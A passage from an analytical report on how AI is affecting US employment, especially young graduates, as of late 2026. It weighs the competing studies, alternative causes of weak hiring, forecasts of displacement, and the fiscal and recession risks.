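Government records that link employers to their workers show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, sorted combinations of industry and state by exposure to AI and found that in the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mainly because hiring fell. These records are much harder to dismiss as a quirk of one company's customers. But they classify people by industry, so a young receptionist at a software firm counts as exposed and a young programmer at a hospital may not.

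A study that looks only at exposed occupations can also miss people who fail to enter them. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café, for instance, is counted as a café worker. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren, avoids this problem because it classifies graduates by major. Each major gets an exposure score based on the jobs its earlier graduates took. If half became programmers, with a score of 0.8, and half became teachers, with a score of 0.4, the major would score 0.6. The researchers then used employment and earnings records to follow successive graduating classes, wherever they worked.

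Compared with graduates of less exposed majors, those in the most exposed group became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job soon after graduating, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries, such as retail and restaurants. The differences shrank as people gained experience and changed jobs, but had not disappeared by the end of the study. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, compared the position of some graduates, especially in computer science, to graduating into a major recession.

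Earnings may be more revealing than employment, because the study counts graduates as employed if they did any work in the quarter after graduation, even a few shifts in a shop (Hill 2026, *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*). Hill, an education analyst who previously thought it too early to judge, now considers it increasingly likely that AI is making things worse for new graduates. But he notes that earnings in the most exposed majors began to weaken before ChatGPT, and that the study cannot separate AI from other causes.

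*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a November commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Unemployed people in those occupations were taking longer to find work, but workers were not leaving their jobs any faster.

AI does not explain the whole slowdown, though. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) of the Richmond Fed found in *Aggregate or Structural?* that job-finding rates had dropped most for people with strong ties to the workforce who came from highly exposed occupations. But this group is too small to account for the national decline, and about half of the decline since mid-2023 came from people in less exposed occupations.

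### Studies that find little or no effect

If AI were shutting graduates out of work, the summer of 2026 should have been a bad one for them, because companies were using AI more than ever and a new class was entering the job market. Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August, so they compared each summer with earlier summers.

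Fairlie and Wu found that recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 was not significantly higher than in previous summers. It also hadn't risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Official unemployment leaves out people who have stopped searching, so they also counted those who said they wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This raised the unemployment rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

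This is good evidence against a sudden crisis in 2026. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline in hiring that began in 2023, because Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years, which would already include some of that decline. Their main comparison also mixes young programmers with young nurses. Unemployment can also stay flat while earnings fall, because a graduate who settles for a badly paid job isn't unemployed.

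The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has looked for disruption across the whole workforce by examining the share of workers in each occupation, which should shift if AI destroys some kinds of work. The lab found no disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, and that the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the spread of AI.

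Two think tanks have looked at young graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be driving their weak job market, and notes that in 2017 they were more likely than they are now to work in jobs that don't require a degree. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no sign that young graduates were ending up in occupations outside their field.

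The last finding seems to conflict with the Census Bureau's evidence of graduates moving into retail and restaurants. This may be partly because the Census researchers looked at the employer's industry, so an accounting graduate who becomes an accountant for a supermarket chain counts as having moved into retail. But the drop in earnings suggests that many graduates also got worse jobs.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. Surveying workers about their actual use is more direct than relying on an exposure score, which only indicates what AI could do. But the surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, when AI was much less capable, and comparing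 people in work provides little information about those who couldn't get a job.

### Why the results differ

These studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. They compare different people and measure different things.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations | Employment at ADP's customers | 19% below the level needed to keep pace |
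| Tucker | Workers aged 22 to 24 in more and less exposed industries and states | Hiring and employment | Employment down 12% in the most exposed fifth |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | New graduates of more and less exposed majors | Employment and earnings | Down 5 points and 13% |
| Kaymak | Workers in more and less exposed occupations | Unemployment and time to find work | Larger rise in unemployment; slower job finding |
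| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates, with earlier summers and other workers | Unemployment in summer 2026 | No significant rise |
| Yale Budget Lab, reported by EconoTimes | The whole workforce | Employment, unemployment and occupational mix | No clear link |
| Edlich and Slok | Occupations that use Claude more and less | Wages and employment | Slower wage growth; no effect on employment |

Age makes the biggest difference. People aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the workers in the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI in November 2022. Young workers in these occupations were therefore less than 6% of all workers in the sample. If their employment had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment would be at most about 1.2% higher. A study of the whole workforce could easily miss an effect of that size, even if AI had caused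 all of it.

In March, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Dallas Fed came to a similar conclusion in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*. They found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, which suggested a slight effect on total unemployment. By September, another Dallas Fed economist, Smith (2026), thought the evidence suggested that generative AI had reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people (*AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*).

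The comparison group matters almost as much. Graduates of majors exposed to AI can fall behind other graduates even if graduates as a whole do no worse than before, so Fairlie and Wu's flat average and the Census Bureau's 5-point gap could both be right.

Exposure scores differ too, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with five alternative measures. Every score reflects what AI could do, or what people used it for, at a particular time. Ratings from GPT-4 may therefore misjudge which jobs are most at risk from the far more capable systems of 2026. If so, the comparison group would include some workers whom AI now affects, which could make the effect look smaller than it is.

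### Other possible causes

Higher interest rates may have reduced hiring of beginners, but they don't explain the pattern across occupations very well. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand, and a firm that stops expanding may stop hiring beginners first. But occupations that are more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations hardly changed. The gap also continued to widen after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

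Their measure of sensitivity comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect on office work. Tucker used another method and estimated that interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment up to mid-2025. He found no evidence that these shocks explained the rapid fall in hiring where exposure was highest.

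Over-hiring during the pandemic explains more of the timing. Office workers could work from home while restaurants and shops closed, and technology firms recruited heavily. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020. By November 2022 it had fallen back to roughly its pre-pandemic level. The decline in exposed jobs had therefore begun before ChatGPT was released, and some of it would have happened anyway.

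However, employment in these occupations kept falling after it returned to its old level, and by mid-2026 it was about 17 points below that level. The pattern also extends beyond the technology industry, since the estimate is almost the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. Over-hiring could still be reducing recruitment if firms kept the people they hired in 2021, but many of those people would now be in their late twenties, and exposed occupations have had no surge of workers aged 26 to 30.

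Remote work is a third possible cause. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so they may be less useful to a firm whose senior staff work from home. The jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can help with, so the two causes are easy to confuse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a study by Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements. The link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring shrank considerably when they accounted for remote work. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation's work remotely.

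In the ADP records, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only a little. A gap also exists in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a role for AI exposure, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. One difference is that Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role.

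Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation. The table shows how much further young people's employment growth in the most exposed fifth fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth, after various adjustments. It covers the firms that the researchers could follow from 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | Yes |
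| Interest rates | 18 | Yes |
| Remote work | 15 | Yes |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 | Borderline |
| All three together | 8 | No |

Half of the gap disappears when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as worse schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate statistically, because highly exposed jobs and graduate jobs are largely the same. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

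A gap also appears in occupations that employ few graduates, where it extends to workers up to age 30. Problems with university education could hardly have caused that. So I would not treat either 18 or 8 points as the effect of AI. The estimate varies that much depending on what one thinks education is measuring.

A general slowdown can also produce some of the same pattern. When firms neither hire nor fire much, people who already have jobs are fairly safe, while newcomers struggle to find work. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more people enter them after the age of 22, and a hiring freeze could hit this age group especially hard. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think firms have cut junior hiring by more than this would explain. They also found a gap among 18- to 21-year-olds, for whom this difference in starting age matters less.

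Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen again stop short of blaming AI in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their revised study. Earlier versions emphasised estimates that adjusted for changes at each firm, which showed a decline of 13% and later 16%. The team discloses that after it improved its data processing, those estimates still showed a decline but depended more on the details of the method. The 19% figure is simpler and easier to check, but it doesn't adjust for trouble at particular firms.

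### Layoffs that firms blame on AI

Some companies have blamed AI for layoffs. According to Fairlie and Wu, the investor Marc Andreessen thinks many of them are using AI as a convenient scapegoat, and said that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI systems run on, has dismissed talk of AI reducing jobs as "complete nonsense". Both men profit from AI, so they have an interest in people believing this. But Altman, who has the same interest and has long expected AI to displace workers, has also said that it had displaced fewer than he expected.

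Andreessen's suspicion is reasonable. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, would probably rather tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient. Firms also have reasons to keep quiet about AI, since customers and the remaining staff may resent it. So company statements could overstate or understate the number of jobs lost to AI.

When a firm honestly attributes layoffs to AI, it can mean several things. Suppose it dismisses 50 people who answer customers' emails. Software may now answer the emails, which is displacement. Or the managers may only expect the software to be ready next year, or need the money to pay for AI computing. The 50 people lose their jobs because of AI in each case, but only the first shows that AI can do their work. If the software isn't ready when the managers expect, the firm may have to hire people again.

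Andreessen's date is also a problem for people who blame AI for the gap among young workers, which had already reached 15% by July 2025. If AI could not do anyone's job before December 2025, most of the gap must have another cause, or firms must have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. The fall in hiring that Tucker found began almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. This timing is one of the better arguments against the AI explanation. One reply is that AI could reduce hiring without doing a whole job. If it saved each senior employee a few hours a week on drafts and simple code, a firm could manage with fewer recruits.

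Records of what happened to workers are more reliable than announcements. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with California's employment department, tracks job loss through unemployment insurance claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its results as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. By contrast, the ADP records and Kaymak's national figures don't show more separations in exposed occupations. California has an unusual concentration of technology firms, so other states might see the same pattern later, or California might just be different.

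But people can usually claim unemployment benefits only after losing a job, so counts of claims, like layoff announcements, leave out graduates who never got one. If the studies of hiring are right, most of the harm so far has fallen on those graduates.

### The job market in late 2026 and how to find the cause

The US job market was very hard on job seekers in the years after ChatGPT's release, although there was no recession. The Richmond Fed groups workers by how strongly attached they are to the workforce. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for the most attached workers and 2 points for the others. The bank's economists had not seen such a large difference in any past recession.

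Conditions have since improved. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reported on 24 September 2026 that evidence was mounting that the year's recovery had regained some momentum after a pause of a few months. Kaymak's November commentary, covering the whole period since late 2022, still found higher unemployment and slower job finding in exposed occupations.

If high interest rates and a general reluctance to hire caused the trouble, young people in occupations exposed to AI should benefit as hiring picks up. If hiring recovers for care assistants and electricians but not for junior programmers and accountants, that would strengthen the evidence that AI is responsible. The evidence would be stronger still if the gap spread to people in their thirties as AI improved, since neither remote work nor pandemic schooling would explain that.

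Researchers could also compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several problems with this approach. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a growing firm may be more likely both to buy it and to hire. Surveys measure adoption poorly, because employees use AI without telling anyone and managers overstate their use. Some firms cut hiring before they adopt AI. If an accounting firm uses AI to win clients from a rival, the jobs may disappear at the rival, which makes adopting AI look better for employment than it is.

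An experiment would avoid the first problem. If a large company gave AI tools to some of its offices at random, any later difference in junior hiring between the offices would probably be due to the tools. But the experiment wouldn't measure jobs lost at competitors. Measuring those losses would require frequent records for every employer in the country, with each worker's age and occupation, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as the ideal data. ADP had removed firms' names from the payroll records they used, so they couldn't match the records to each firm's use of AI and compared states instead. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by about 19% in the states where people used Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states where people used it least.

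## How large and how fast could the disruption become?

Forecasts of AI's effect on American jobs run from almost no change to one worker in five unemployed. They differ partly because forecasters count different things. Dario Amodei predicted a level of unemployment, while the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated how many workers AI will displace, including those who soon find other work. If 9% of workers lost their jobs to AI over ten years and most found new ones within a few months, the unemployment rate would hardly change.

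### Amodei's warning

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He thought it quite possible that the economy would grow by 10% a year while 20% of people had no work.

The US labour force is about 170 million people, and unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. A rise to 10% would put about 10 million more people out of work, and a rise to 20% about 27 million. In the worst year after the 2008 financial crisis, the rate was slightly below 10%.

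Amodei's argument rests on companies letting AI do whole jobs as it improves. In 2025 they used it mainly to help employees, but he expected the change within as little as a couple of years. According to Axios, firms would first stop adding jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace staff with AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. If many firms are waiting for agents to become good enough, they could all start cutting jobs at about the same time.

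The early part of his forecast period has passed without such a rise. Payroll records show that young workers' employment in exposed occupations has fallen by about 11% since late 2022, far less than half. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect on the US labour market and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. His main reason, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, is that AI's abilities are very uneven. There is no occupation in the Labor Department's database for which Claude handles every task, and people still have to direct complex work and catch mistakes. But McCrory accepted that hiring of young people had weakened in exposed jobs, and that AI capable of automating innovation could change the outlook.

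Amodei has changed his emphasis several times. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass. In May he suggested that people would expand the last 10% of their jobs to fill the day. In June he again warned of lasting job loss, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. By December, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*, he said that risks to employment might limit how fast companies deploy AI in the United States, though he opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry. Critics accuse him of hyping his own product, which is a reason to examine his evidence closely, but his forecast still has more than three years to run.

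### Goldman Sachs and the next recession

Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15% in the United States and other developed economies. On that basis, he estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, notes that Briggs and a colleague estimated displacement at 6 to 7% in August 2025, within a range of 3 to 14%. They made the same productivity assumption then, so the estimate is sensitive to how they convert productivity gains into job losses.

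In June 2026 Briggs described the 9% as 15 million workers over a decade, which is 125,000 a month if the displacement is spread evenly. In September 2026 American employers laid off 1.6 million people and hired 5.4 million, according to official figures cited in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If Briggs is right, the displacement would add about 8% to monthly layoffs, and the decade's total would equal a little over nine months of layoffs at September's rate.

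Comparing the forecast job losses with ordinary turnover may make them look milder than they are. Many people who lose a job in ordinary turnover find another in the same line of work, but a clerk displaced by software may find that every employer is cutting clerks. Briggs also doesn't expect the losses to be spread evenly over time. He found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady while the economy was growing. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose.

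While orders are coming in, a firm may buy new software but keep its clerks, because reorganising the office would disrupt profitable work. When sales fall, it needs to save money and has less work to disrupt. If half of Briggs's 15 million lost their jobs during a two-year recession, that would add more than 300,000 layoffs a month, equal to a fifth of September's total, when other firms were also cutting jobs and few were hiring.

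If Briggs is right about timing, the low number of layoffs in 2026 is weak evidence of what will happen in a downturn. But his evidence has weaknesses. Recessions hit factories hard with or without new machines, and firms that moved production abroad would also have left a permanent drop in routine jobs. His argument is also hard to test while the economy is growing, because it can explain both few layoffs now and many later. It would look much weaker if office jobs exposed to AI recovered along with other jobs after a recession.

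That test may not come soon. Goldman expects growth of 2.4% and no recession in 2027, with another year of little hiring and little firing before AI displacement has a larger effect. Macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November also expected continued growth, and their most common answer for when the next recession would start was 2029 or later (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026). But job growth had slowed to about 50,000 a month by mid-November (Lichtenberg, *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public*, 2026), and payrolls then fell that month, when forecasters had expected a gain (International Business Times, *Jobs Were Expected to Climb by 86,000 in November. They Fell Instead*, 2026). A single month of job losses does not amount to a recession, and statisticians often revise these figures.

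### The case for slower change

Berger doubts that AI will cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 but longer lasting. He expects recessions to remain the main cause of unemployment. He thinks AI will change work one occupation after another over years and probably decades, though some will change quickly. He points to software developers, whose work AI has changed more than most but whose share of American employment grew over the past year. Even if he is right, AI could still do serious harm, since a translator could lose a career in two years while national unemployment stayed at 4%.

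The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which can still be important. They argue that AI itself improves faster than developers can turn it into dependable products, and that organisations adopt those products more slowly still. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, however good the system is.

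Narayanan also expects people to keep a great deal of work. Lichtenberg reports that Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich in which the meat shrinks while the bun grows, because AI does more of the core task and people spend more time supervising and checking it. Narayanan also expects AI to do for mental work what cranes did for physical work, where people still build skyscrapers but no longer carry the steel. The sandwich comparison holds only as long as people are better than AI at checking. If one AI system can reliably check another's work, people may spend less time on checking too.

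The political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep employees for reasons unrelated to output, such as having people to boss around and someone to share the blame. These habits could protect jobs for years in comfortable firms. They would protect jobs less if a new competitor entered the market without those staff, or if a recession forced even comfortable firms to cut costs.

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used), or roughly 0.7% over ten years. He reasoned that most tasks exposed to AI were of low value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. This much-quoted estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because AI has since become much more reliable, which weakens the second part of his argument. His own task model also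 shows that a small gain in productivity does not rule out large displacement.

### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. Economists gave an average probability of 47% to the moderate scenario and 14% to the rapid one, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

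The median respondent in each group expected much better AI but predicted economic growth of only about 2.5% a year. The economists attributed the low figure to slow adoption, an ageing population and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained growth of 10% or more.

Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected unemployment of only about 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. That is far below Amodei's range, but they also expected many people to leave the workforce. They thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They were very unsure of the 55% figure, with an 80% range of 45.5% to 61%. The Congressional Budget Office,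 which makes official projections for Congress, expects about 62% in 2050.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long run more because they differ on what very capable AI would do to the economy than because they differ on how fast AI will improve. Two people can agree on when AI will match the best programmers and still disagree about how many programmers will have jobs, so better AI will not settle the dispute by itself.

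### Capabilities, adoption and demand

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, show how much each assumption matters. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and McCrory is a co-author. They first multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of the time that people use AI for those tasks. If AI can affect 50% of tasks and people use it for them 60% of the time, it affects 30% of all work. They then make assumptions about how often AI replaces the worker and how many new tasks people get.

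| For 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Occasions on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Economic growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

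Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for these scenarios. Unemployment reaches Amodei's range only in the extreme scenario, which combines rapid progress, rapid adoption and no new tasks for people. It also requires growth of 15% a year, more than three times the rate in the best year of the 1990s internet boom. But the three scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027, so the calm of 2026 fits all of them.

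The unemployment figures also depend on how quickly pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, if the pay of office and professional workers adjusted at once, total unemployment would be only 3.1%, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI, so a low unemployment rate would not show that workers had escaped harm. If pay adjusted very slowly, unemployment would be 15.2% and their pay would be slightly higher than without AI.

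Evidence on AI capabilities has moved towards the faster forecasts. The AI evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the horizon on largely software tasks had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would pass a 40-hour working week in early 2027 and reach nearly seven working weeks by November 2027.

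In the moderate scenario of Karger and colleagues' survey, AI does almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days by 2030. METR's trend suggests that this could happen well before then. But the survey's scenario requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as a person, while METR's horizon is the length of task that AI completes only half the time, and an employer who has to redo every second task saves little. Many jobs also lack the clear, checkable answers of METR's main tests, although METR found that models were improving on tasks that are harder to score too.

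Adoption has been slower, though estimates differ widely. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compares the main American surveys:

| Source | Who uses AI |
|---|---|
| Census Bureau | About 20% of firms |
| National household survey | Over 40% of people in work |
| Ramp, a company that manages business expenses | Over 50% of its clients pay for AI |
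| Survey of executives | Over 80% of employees, by the executives' account |

Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of employees who work at a firm that uses AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. Ramp's clients include an unusually large number of technology companies. None of these figures measures how much work AI does, since a firm counts as a user even if it only uses AI to draft the occasional email. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that in mid-2026 people used AI on only 10% of the occasions when it could help. In the Census survey, 5% of firms reported that AI had affected employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses.

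SIEPR points to the personal computer as a precedent. Firms invested heavily in computers in the 1980s, but also had to buy suitable software, retrain people and reorganise, and the economic gains did not appear until the late 1990s. AI could spread faster because most offices already have the computers and connections it needs, and an agent that can learn a firm's procedures might reduce the work of reorganising. The speed matters a great deal to workers. Over twenty years, many people in a shrinking occupation would retire and young people could choose another, whereas over three years most of those affected would be mid-career.

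The remaining disagreement is about demand. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario partly answers Berger's question about what the extra output would be for. In that scenario, the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, but total pay is almost the same, so virtually all the extra income goes to owners of capital. They create far more jobs for people if they spend it on restaurants, house building and care than if they invest it in data centres or buy things that AI produces. The model includes no rapid advance in robots, so people who lose office jobs can still move into physical work. With good robots, much of that work would no longer be open to them.

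### When displaced workers stop spending

People who lose their jobs buy less, which reduces other people's incomes. Suppose a displaced worker spends $20,000 a year less, and everyone who loses income as a result cuts their own spending by half of what they lose. Shops and landlords lose $20,000, the people they buy from lose $10,000, the next group loses $5,000, and so on, for a total loss approaching $40,000. If the affected businesses lay off staff, unemployment spreads to people whose work AI cannot do.

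However, the firm that replaced the worker has saved a salary, which it may use to cut its prices, invest more or pay its shareholders. Demand falls only to the extent that less of this money is spent, or that it is spent later, than if the worker had received it. That is likely at first, because wealthy shareholders usually spend a smaller share of any extra income than workers do.

Gita Gopinath, then the second-highest official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned in a 2024 speech, *Crisis Amplifier?*, that AI could turn an ordinary downturn into a much deeper one. Like Briggs, she thought firms that had automated in good times would lay off workers in a downturn. Korinek and colleagues leave this feedback out of their model, so unemployment in their extreme scenario could exceed 11.9%.

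The main objection is that governments and central banks know how to deal with weak demand. A central bank can cut interest rates, and a government can send people money. These measures should work well if AI displaces a few million people over several years. They would work less well near full automation, when machines could do most of the work created by the extra spending.

### When wages no longer pay the bills

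Governments raise much of their revenue from wages, through income taxes and social insurance contributions. The labour share of income in the United States fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Korinek and colleagues start from a more conventional figure of 60%, and in their extreme scenario the labour share falls to 45% by 2030.

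That need not reduce total revenue, because the economy is also larger. Suppose a government takes 25% of labour income and 15% of capital income, and that the economy without AI would produce 100 units. The table applies these rates to the extreme scenario and to a less productive variant that Korinek and colleagues describe, in which AI displaces many workers but adds only 7% to output.

| Units of income | Without AI | Extreme scenario | Less productive variant |
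|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 132 | 107 |
| Labour income | 60 | 60 | 56 |
| Capital income | 40 | 73 | 52 |
| Tax revenue | 21.0 | 25.8 | 21.7 |
| Cost of replacing office and professional workers' lost income | 0 | 12 | 6 |

Government revenue rises in both scenarios, but the increase would cover only part of the cost of compensating the workers who lose out: about 40% in the extreme scenario and about 10% in the variant. The public finances would therefore suffer mainly because many more people would need help. Pension and health schemes that depend on payroll taxes would be in more trouble than the government as a whole, because total pay would stagnate or fall.

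The problem could be worse than in the illustration, because capital income is harder to tax than wages. Shareholders can often postpone tax on a gain until they sell, and they may live in another country. A country that buys its AI from abroad could lose taxes on wages without being able to tax most of the profits. Karger and colleagues also cite research which found that tax systems let firms deduct the cost of automation while taxing labour, which gives them a reason to automate too much.

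In *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024), IMF staff advised governments to strengthen taxes on capital income but argued against a special tax on AI because such a tax could slow productivity growth. Amodei disagrees about the AI tax and has suggested that governments take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from the use of their models.

Economists who worry less about revenue reply that the income still exists and that legislators can change what they tax. In the extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times what office and professional workers lose. But Korinek and colleagues estimate that compensating those workers would take about 9% of national income, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people. No government has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology. After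 Chinese imports closed American factories, most affected regions received no comparable compensation.

### If the investment boom ends

AI could also cause a recession by disappointing investors. Technology companies' current plans would raise spending on data centres and chips by $500 billion above the 2026 level, according to Econbrowser. This spending supports jobs for builders, electricians and equipment makers. It adds to economic growth only while it is rising, so growth would slow if companies held it steady and slow further if they cut it.

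The stock market would spread the damage. Technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms, depending on how they are defined. If their share prices collapsed, households with pensions and savings in shares would feel poorer and spend less. Companies that had borrowed to build data centres might be unable to repay, and their lenders could then lend less to other businesses.

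In the November survey, macroeconomists named a collapse in AI-related spending as the most likely cause of the next recession. Lichtenberg reported that the research firm Capital Economics thinks the boom in AI shares is in its final stages. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the British financial system, had warned in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that the share prices of AI-focused technology companies looked stretched.

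People have been warning of a crash for some time, though, and the boom has continued. Goldman's forecast of 2.4% growth in 2027 assumes no recession, and most of the surveyed macroeconomists expect none soon. A fall in share prices wouldn't necessarily cause a banking crisis. That depends largely on how much of the spending companies have financed with debt, because shareholders can absorb losses that would bankrupt a lender.

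A crash of this kind could happen because AI turned out to be less useful than investors had hoped. People would then lose their jobs because AI could do too little, not because it had automated their work. A crash could also happen if AI worked very well but competition pushed its price so low that its makers earned little. Investors would then lose money while employers got cheap AI that could replace staff.

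If AI disappoints investors and a recession follows, it might still displace workers. Investors may be counting on systems that transform the whole economy, but a firm can cut costs with one that only handles invoices. The internet boom ended in this way, with a collapse in share prices and a recession that began in 2001. Yet productivity kept growing quickly, and output recovered before employment did. Routine jobs also disappeared permanently in that recession, as they did in some others.

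## Who would be hurt, how badly and for how long?

Most people who lose a job find another, but many earn less for years afterwards, and some die sooner than they otherwise would have. No one has been able to follow workers displaced by AI over decades, because companies haven't used it widely for that long. The best evidence therefore comes from people who lost their jobs to recessions, factory closures, imports or earlier machines.

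### Earnings after a mass layoff

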